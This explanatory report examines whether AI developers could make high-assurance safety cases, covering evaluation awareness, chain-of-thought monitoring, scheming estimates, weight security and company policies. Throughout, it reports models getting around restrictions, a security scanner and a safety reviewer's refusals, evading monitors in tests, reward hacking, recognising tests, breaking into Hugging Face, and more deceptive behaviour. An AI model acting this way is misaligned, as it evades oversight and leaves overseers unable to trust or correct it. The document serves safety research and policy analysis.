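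A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic therefore uses interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Even frequent suspicion of a test would be no problem if the model behaved the same way regardless. Readers need to know the size and direction of the effect to adjust the audit results.

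Some failures escape testing because nobody thought to test for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for long periods, which began getting around its restrictions once employees were using it. The company's existing tests had not caught this. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole working sessions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. This is a sensible way to fix problems that a company can observe and survive, but a scheming model that waits for a decisive opportunity might not produce any small failures to learn from.

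### Reading the model's reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have other models read it for signs of misbehaviour. This monitoring is one of the main tools for control, so its reliability affects whether a developer can claim a fourfold or tenfold cut.

Astra's reasoning is less useful for this than Sol's. It is shorter and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this control by asking models to solve problems while following a rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the rule 61% of the time, Sol 16% and GPT-5.5 under 2%.

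OpenAI's strongest evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors, so the evidence shows that Astra can evade them but not that it tends to. In one sabotage test, a monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions missed almost nothing when set to catch as much as possible. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed in unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that require little written reasoning. However, the number of such tasks is growing.

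If later models continue the trend, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that current monitoring would detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It said it would not accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that do not depend on the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, told The Stack that current monitoring "has no good substitute now". Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

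Average behaviour improved from Sol to Astra, but the monitors became less reliable. The monitors' reliability is more relevant to the high-assurance bar, because Greenblatt's calculation is about the small chance that a well-behaved model is scheming. In that case, safety depends on whether the monitors work against a model that is trying to evade them.

### The case for a lower starting estimate

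Optimists can reject the first step of the calculation. For someone who thinks the chance of scheming is 1%, the risk only has to fall by a further factor of four to reach 0.25%, and Greenblatt himself thinks control could probably achieve that.

There are reasons to start with a lower estimate than his. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models such as DeepSeek R1 can reason about how to reach goals, know a great deal about AI training, have enough room in their chains of thought to plan a takeover, and sometimes exploit flaws in how they are scored. The author would once have given such models a real chance of being schemers, but their reasoning in ordinary training contains no traces of scheming, even for a version of R1 whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

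The misbehaviour that developers do find also mostly looks like something else. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In one case, its long-running model openly told the user that it was getting around a security scanner. This kind of behaviour is also responding to training. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training had finished, Sol tried to get around a refusal from an automated safety reviewer in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, Sol worked around warnings and access restrictions in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

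This evidence should lower the estimate for today's models. How far it applies to TEDAI is less clear, because TEDAI would have more to gain from scheming and a better chance of succeeding. The argument from clean reasoning also depends on the reasoning being a reliable record, which has become harder to assume since Astra.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The policy does not specify how small the remaining risk must be.

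Anthropic's argument for its current models shows how far that standard is from Greenblatt's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, each of which makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If "very unlikely" meant 3%, the safeguards would have to prevent catastrophe about 92% of the time to bring the risk down to 0.25%, but the report claims only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent it. The report also claims that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. This lack would lower the risk from today's models, but a developer could hardly make the same claim about TEDAI.

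## Whether model weights could be secured in time

A developer could prove that its model is not scheming and still lack a safety case, because the proof would not cover a stolen copy. A thief could run the copy where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to stop refusing requests or to pursue new goals.

Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless", since users can bypass them. A thief can do the same with a stolen model. Theft also saves almost the whole cost of training, reported as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which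 the weights may reveal. Running the model also takes computing power, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

Greenblatt does not think that theft by a foreign state would be an existential catastrophe in itself, but it could substantially raise the risk of one. How unlikely theft has to be depends on how much risk it would add:

P(theft) × added risk if stolen ≤ share of the allowance for theft

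If a theft of model weights would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, a 5% chance of theft would use up a developer's entire 0.25% risk allowance. If theft gets a third of the allowance, the total chance of theft can be at most about 1.7% over the company's lifetime and across all its dangerous models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, based on which attackers each level should stop.

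| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
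| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

A company cannot make up for weak security in one area with strength in another. Excellent network defences do not stop a bribed engineer or protect a forgotten copy of the weights.

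A safety case might need SL5 and still fail with it, because even SL5 does not guarantee that the weights won't be stolen. RAND describes it as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. If SL5 left a 10% chance of theft, and theft added 5 percentage points of risk, the possibility of theft would add 0.5 percentage points, twice the total risk Greenblatt allows.

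### What SL5 would demand

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It expected companies to need help from the national security community, and thought some measures could take years. It also thought that off-the-shelf products could not yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. This is a problem for any company that sells access to its best model online. RAND called for new hardware that would let companies serve customers at SL5.

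*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, gives a more detailed plan. The task force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

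Under the draft, a company would develop and use its most capable models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in "enclaves" inside that network, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Because the weights are so large, this limit could prevent theft even if every other defence failed. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 231 days.

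The limit would also hinder the company's own work. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Companies might no longer be able to train one model across several sites, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that companies could carry training updates between sites once a day. Inside an enclave, staff could run only tested and signed code, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone. Under RAND's version, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

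RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Some thought a company could limit the rate of output with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought this would cause severe disruption without stopping thieves.

AI companies cannot close all the gaps in their security by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial chipmakers do not try to protect against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them in 2028 has to involve chipmakers well before then. AI companies may also need government help to vet their employees thoroughly enough.

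### The premise and its exception

Greenblatt assumes that a safety case for TEDAI would very likely require securing the model's weights to at least RAND's SL5. He doubts that any company could reach that level in time, particularly without crippling its productivity. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, reached a similar conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity in February 2026, he said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of building, within two years, models that the company's old policy implied it should protect from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to protect them in time unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar.

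Karnofsky was defending a decision to drop the old requirement, which gave him a reason to stress how hard it was to meet. But he had worked on the policy full-time for a year and watched Anthropic try to plan for the requirement. He thinks the company could not reach SL5 while developing and selling models at anything like its current pace, but he does not claim that SL5 is impossible.

Greenblatt says weaker security would be enough if attackers would find it cheaper and faster to train their own model than to steal one, but he thinks making theft that hard would very likely require SL5 too. A theft that saved an attacker very little time and money might also be tolerable, and the threat of American retaliation could deter some attempts.

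The exception can only apply to attackers who are able to train such a model themselves. A criminal gang can't, so it always gains from theft, but China might be able to. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, even though the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. A Chinese developer that stole a new American model might therefore save about half a year. That would be a large saving if AI were by then doing research ten times as fast as people do now, because half a year would equal five years of work at today's pace.

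Competitors can also copy much of a model's capability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Research ideas are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

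These leaks make it cheaper for a rival to train its own model, which makes the weights less worth stealing. Read literally, the exception would therefore require less weight security from a developer that leaked everything else. But nobody would be safer, since the rival would still get a similar model without the original developer's safeguards. Greenblatt says a safety case might have to cover algorithmic secrets as well as weights, which would close this loophole.

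### Anthropic's lower requirement

Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can replace all of a company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. It thinks a developer should then make a strong argument that stolen weights would not make anyone, including groups backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

SL4 seems too low for that, because RAND meant it for standard state operations, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority one. Anthropic answers that companies should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime for the industry. If the US and China both enforced such a regime, their developers would not have to treat each other as threats, and SL4 might be enough to stop everyone else. Without one, the strongest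 attackers remain and Greenblatt's argument for SL5 still applies.

Anthropic does not promise to reach even SL4 on its own. It plans to maintain its existing protections, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It also plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. This research could make SL5 more achievable later, but a safety case needs defences already in place. Karnofsky also doubts that weights are the right priority. He worries that Anthropic's focus on them led it to neglect many small improvements that would protect against a wider range of threats.

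### How far there is to go

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about SL3, two levels short of Greenblatt's requirement. This is a commentator's estimate, and some evidence suggests it is too high. An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026. Using the model is different from copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to protect against attackers who pose as insiders. In an undated talk, *Security*, the speaker said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

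Security vetting may be further behind. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also said AI companies do little vetting. Nobody has confirmed his claim about spies, but RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

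The measures needed to reach a given RAND level also increase as attackers improve, because RAND defines each level by the attacker it must stop. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes AI agents that can now carry out complex cyber operations by themselves. A gang equipped with such agents might get past measures that would have stopped it in 2024. Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix weaknesses first, although AI is less help with guarding buildings or interviewing job applicants. A model could also copy out its own weights, which is easier to imagine after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat and expect many of the same defences to work, but their draft includes no measures specifically for it.

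### The case that SL5 is reachable

RAND's list of SL5 measures excludes anything that required novel research or might turn out to be infeasible. Companies would still have to develop many of the measures, but this mainly takes engineering, money and time, whereas nobody knows what evidence would rule out scheming. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo is the first author of the RAND study that called SL5 impossible at the time.

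The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed to its draft, though this does not mean they endorse it. If the Task Force hits the early end of its target, a company could just about meet Greenblatt's deadline of January 2029, but it would have to decide by mid-2028, or earlier if TEDAI arrived sooner.

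SL5 might also set a developer back less than Greenblatt fears. Thiergart and colleagues imagine a company that makes most of its money by using its best model internally to automate research. Such a company could keep that model on an isolated network and sell weaker ones to the public. Karnofsky, however, considers restricting models to very limited settings similar to a pause. Whether a developer can adopt SL5 and stay at the frontier may therefore depend on how much it still needs revenue from selling its best model. The premise is strongest for a company that sells its best model and gets no help from a government.

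RAND's experts disagreed about how well the measures would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, which would make Greenblatt's premise wrong. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, a company could implement every measure on the SL5 list and still have no safety case.

A company's own experience would not settle whether its weights are secure, because it might never find out about a successful theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that had seen no sign of theft for two years would still have to explain why it expected to detect a theft if one occurred.

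## What developers have promised and what they admit they cannot show

In January 2025 Greenblatt found that no frontier developer's safety policy clearly committed it to making high-assurance safety cases. Since then, OpenAI has begun requiring a safety case for much of its research, while Anthropic has replaced its promise to make safety cases with regular risk reports.

A promise to write a safety case means little unless the company also says how strong the case must be. Even a strict standard may not bind a company that can waive it when a competitor releases something dangerous. The table compares three policies on these points: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in 2026. Mowshowitz reviews the Anthropic rewrite in detail in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy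 v3*.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company argue? | That its safeguards work, in a report on each model that crosses a threshold | That a model with a critical capability is safe enough to launch, in a safety case | How large the risks are, in a report every three to six months |
| To what standard? | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Severe risks are down to an acceptable level | A "strong argument", recommended for the whole industry |
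| Who decides? | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Internal councils | The chief science officer and chief executive, with the board and a trust |
| Can the company waive it? | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Its adoption of the rules may depend on what other companies do | It can change the policy at any time |

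None of the three sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and none gives the final decision to an outside regulator.

### What "sufficiently minimize" demands

OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to severe harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for instance by helping a novice make a known pathogen. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new danger, for instance by planning and carrying out attacks on well-defended computer systems by itself. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards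 during development.

In practice, the phrase refers to a procedure. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on how the safeguards work and how staff checked them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reads both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which senior management can reject. Two people could both follow this procedure even if one would accept a 1% chance of thousands of deaths and the other only a one-in-a-million chance. They could approve the same model for different reasons, or disagree about it without either breaking a rule.

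The framework is stricter than Greenblatt's standard in that it covers disasters far smaller than the loss of humanity. But none of its three categories covers insiders who use a model's labour to seize power, which his safety case would have to rule out.

TEDAI would very probably meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for the automation of AI research, which is either a superhuman research scientist or several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, and its rule was to halt further development until it had. This is a real commitment to stop at about the level of capability that Greenblatt is worried about, though OpenAI also sets the standard for resuming development.

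On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Before the designation was final, the company had paused many research jobs involving Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. After the designation, OpenAI decided that its new safeguards were good enough and released Astra that same month.

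In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also anticipated something like the Hugging Face break-in. It warned that a model good at hacking might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitors that the company uses to track every other risk. OpenAI therefore required safeguards against misalignment once a model reached the High threshold for cyberattacks. The requirement covered only large-scale internal deployment, so it would not have applied to the break-in, which happened earlier, during testing.

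OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. Its November system card for GPT-6.2 still used the High and Critical thresholds. The card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI had released that reached the High threshold for automating AI research. In the framework's 2025 text, the only safeguard attached to that threshold is better security. OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but Mowshowitz doubts these steps would be enough when they mattered most.

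### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

These conditions do not keep the risk low, though they are reasonable if the aim is to avoid making the world worse. If a rival's model created a 10% chance of catastrophe and OpenAI's looser safeguards would raise it to 10.2%, OpenAI could argue that the increase is not meaningful. Yet those 0.2 percentage points would use up most of the 0.25% that Greenblatt allows a company over its lifetime. OpenAI's model could also pose a risk well above 0.2% on its own, because the calculation counts only what the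 model adds to the existing risk.

### A written justification for regulators

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. When it published this policy in May 2026, the company said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But the new policy comes closer to requiring a safety case. OpenAI has to write down why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. Those conditions correspond to what Buhl and colleagues describe as the scope of a safety case.

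This policy also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so it could publish a limit on that probability. Instead, it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and accepts the remaining risk if it falls within "acceptable levels", with some margin for safety.

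The top tier for loss of control in OpenAI's policy describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, which is close to TEDAI. A model is in this tier only if monitoring it and its chain of thought can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control, so a safety case for it could not rest on monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It does not explain what evidence could show that a model in the top tier was safe.

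### The September proposal

OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in reinforcement learning is more concrete. It covers the stage of training where OpenAI's models have caused the most problems, and has three technical parts.

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way nobody intended. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants both AI agents and people to check the training tasks for flaws a model could exploit, and wants the programs that score its work to penalise it for trying. Those programs should not see the model's chain of thought, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its real reasoning. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block a run if this passes a set threshold.
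- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using partly trained versions of the model itself, after checking that this is safe. They should also attack every service the model can reach during training, such as a stored copy of the internet. Agents' transcripts should be tamper-proof.
- **Monitoring.** Developers should set their live monitoring to miss as few misaligned actions as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. An urgent alert should reach a person on call as well as pausing the run.

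The threshold for recognising tests is the closest thing here to a numerical standard, but its effect depends on where a company sets it. To block a model like GPT-6 Astra, it would have needed to be below the 41% that Apollo found for that model.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the proposal would also have several senior managers review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. They would include the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause. Developers would also track where they had used each model's output, for example to train or grade another model, so that they could undo the damage if the original model turned out to be misaligned.

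Managers who read the same document and face the same release schedule will tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the protection of having three vetoes. If each manager had a 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, a flawed case would get past all three less than 3% of the time, but shared mistakes would make that more likely. Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

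The guidelines also call for written dissents, including "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and work out why. After a real incident, the developer should find the root cause and publish what happened. Mowshowitz would count any misaligned action a model attempted as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. Otherwise a developer might learn about a model's intentions only when the safeguards failed.

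He calls the full list good and says that following it would put developers far ahead of where they are. He does not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that a company will list the ways a model could fail, deal with each, and treat the list as complete.

Because the guidelines don't extend past training, a company could make an excellent safety case for a training run and then give the finished model to millions of users, or to its own staff, without making another. The guidelines also focus mainly on what the model might do, so they leave open how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.

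### Safety cases in use

By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that tracks research jobs across the company. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number when a researcher starts it, and the computers running the model check with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor flags a problem and the decision is made to stop the job, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops.

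OpenAI's requirement for a safety case as part of its research process goes well beyond anything in the policies Greenblatt examined, but it is unclear how much each case proves. The requirement covers training, testing and even data processing. OpenAI could hardly write the kind of argument Greenblatt describes for every such job, so either many jobs share one case or most of the cases are short.

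OpenAI does not appear to have published any of these safety cases. Its account of 18 November describes the safeguards that the cases presumably rely on. The company trains frontier models without live access to the internet, and has its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, which is looser than the procedure in the 2025 framework. Without an example, outsiders can't tell whether a typical case sets a limit on risk, or whether reviewers have ever rejected one.

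On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards, and said that their work would complement its safety cases. The assessors get some of the access that OpenAI's own researchers have, including to unreleased models, training data and staff. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will use interpretability to examine models during training.

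Apollo's part looks most like a review of a safety case. Six of its staff will spend four months testing four claims, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model were reasoning about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

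The other claims depend heavily on the detection claim. That claim also looks the most doubtful, because GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These terms are fairly good, but in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised more: evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from that promise.

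### Google DeepMind's reviews

Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into its policy before OpenAI did. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that reaches one of these levels. That month it also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly speed up AI research. This addition is important because a scheming model could do great damage inside a company before any customer used it.

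The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it has time to prepare. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes its rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve a response plan. The examples are two councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google. All three are internal, and the policy lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

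Google DeepMind publishes capability test results for individual models. Its researchers have also published parts of possible safety cases, including tests in 2025 meant to show that a model lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to scheme. Those tests could support only an argument that the model is unable to scheme. The company does not appear to have published a complete safety case that one of its councils used to approve a launch. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviewers are, although they can see that the policy calls for an argument.

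### Anthropic's promises before 2026

Anthropic made the clearest promises, though its staff sometimes described them in stronger terms than the written policy used. Nick Joseph, its head of training, said the company should pause if it could not remove the dangers of its models. The policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The case had to identify the "most immediate and relevant risks" from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

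That is a promise to write a safety case, for a model less capable than TEDAI. The case would cover only the most immediate risks, and would argue that they had been reduced to an acceptable level, not removed. The policy provided for withdrawing a model or stopping further training if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. But it also allowed the company to lower those requirements if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate, but it would not have had to pause.

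Mowshowitz writes that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic expecting it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe was relying on Joseph's version. As Mowshowitz reads the new policy, it commits Anthropic to nothing, and outsiders mostly have to trust the company's judgment.

### What has changed since January 2025

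Greenblatt's finding still holds for these three companies. It would be wrong if one of them promised to make a safety argument for every model that could pose an existential risk, to hold that argument to a standard that clearly means very low risk, and to keep the promise even when competitors are careless. OpenAI's internal rule about safety cases partly meets the first condition, but none of the three companies has a policy that meets the rest.

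A company could read "sufficiently minimize" or "acceptable" very strictly, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that its requirements can stop a release. Tests had shown that the model was more deceptive and more willing to exceed its instructions than the one before it. But Greenblatt's standard would also require the company to hold back a model that had passed its tests, if passing them was not strong enough evidence that it was safe.

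OpenAI has been open about how far it is from providing such evidence. In September it acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November it said it relied heavily on containment to prevent harm during training because it could not yet fully rely on alignment. Twelve days later, Anews reported OpenAI's warning that people might struggle to control a system that far exceeded their understanding, even if it was designed to follow human intentions.

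OpenAI has made its firmest promises about systems it has not built. In September it said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). In the November post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. They asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

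These statements promise a high standard, but OpenAI has not yet said how anyone would show that a system met it. OpenAI begins to address this in the November post. It proposes that the first industry-wide limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that developers should use perplexity, among other measures, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of ten means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers could use perplexity to compare how capable their models are and decide when to require stricter monitoring. A low score would not show that a model was safe, so developers would still need to agree on how good the monitoring had to be.

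## From safety cases to risk reports

Suppose a company has studied a new model for months and still cannot tell whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in 50. If the company needs a safety case, it cannot proceed, because it has not shown that the model is safe. If it only needs a risk report, it can proceed after publishing its uncertainty and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's policy used to work roughly like a safety case, but since February 2026 it has relied on risk reports.

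### When Anthropic had to argue that risk was low

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic chose tests in advance to show when a model needed stronger safeguards. It reversed the burden of proof in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was still well short of each dangerous capability, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

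By May 2025 Anthropic felt that it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would not help people build chemical or biological weapons. It had not shown that they would let an amateur build one, but it switched on stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, anyway. These include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security. That same month Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model by tricking the filters than through theft of the weights.

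The affirmative case on misalignment was due only once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but conceded that the ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic had already found a way to depend less on that judgment. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. These reports examine how an AI that companies or governments use heavily might raise the odds of a later catastrophe, for example by planting security flaws in code. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had tried out the format the previous October on the models Anthropic offered that summer. It came with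 two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

Two weeks after its judgment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the requirement to make an affirmative case about misalignment. The requirement had apparently never taken effect.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, draws his main lesson from the weapons safeguards. In the nine months after switching them on, Anthropic put a lot of effort, including a well-funded randomised trial, into finding out how dangerous its models were. It still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good argument that it was low. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone.

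He had once pictured a company crossing a single threshold, announcing that its models were dangerous and campaigning for governments to act before it was too late. He now expects developers to lose the ability to show that risk is low long before they can convince outsiders that it is high.

A strict standard of proof widens the grey zone. A company that estimated a 3% risk from its models would be at 12 times Greenblatt's limit, but its only evidence for a sceptical politician might be the opinions of its own staff. If the limit were 5%, the same company might have a safety case.

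Being in the grey zone is no evidence that going ahead is safe. Anthropic was in it in May 2025 and chose the cautious option, which was manageable because it meant adding filters and security. At the next thresholds, the old policy would have required safeguards that Karnofsky saw no way to build in time, so the cautious option would have been a pause. The evidence might be no less clear than in 2025, but acting on it would be a much greater sacrifice for the company.

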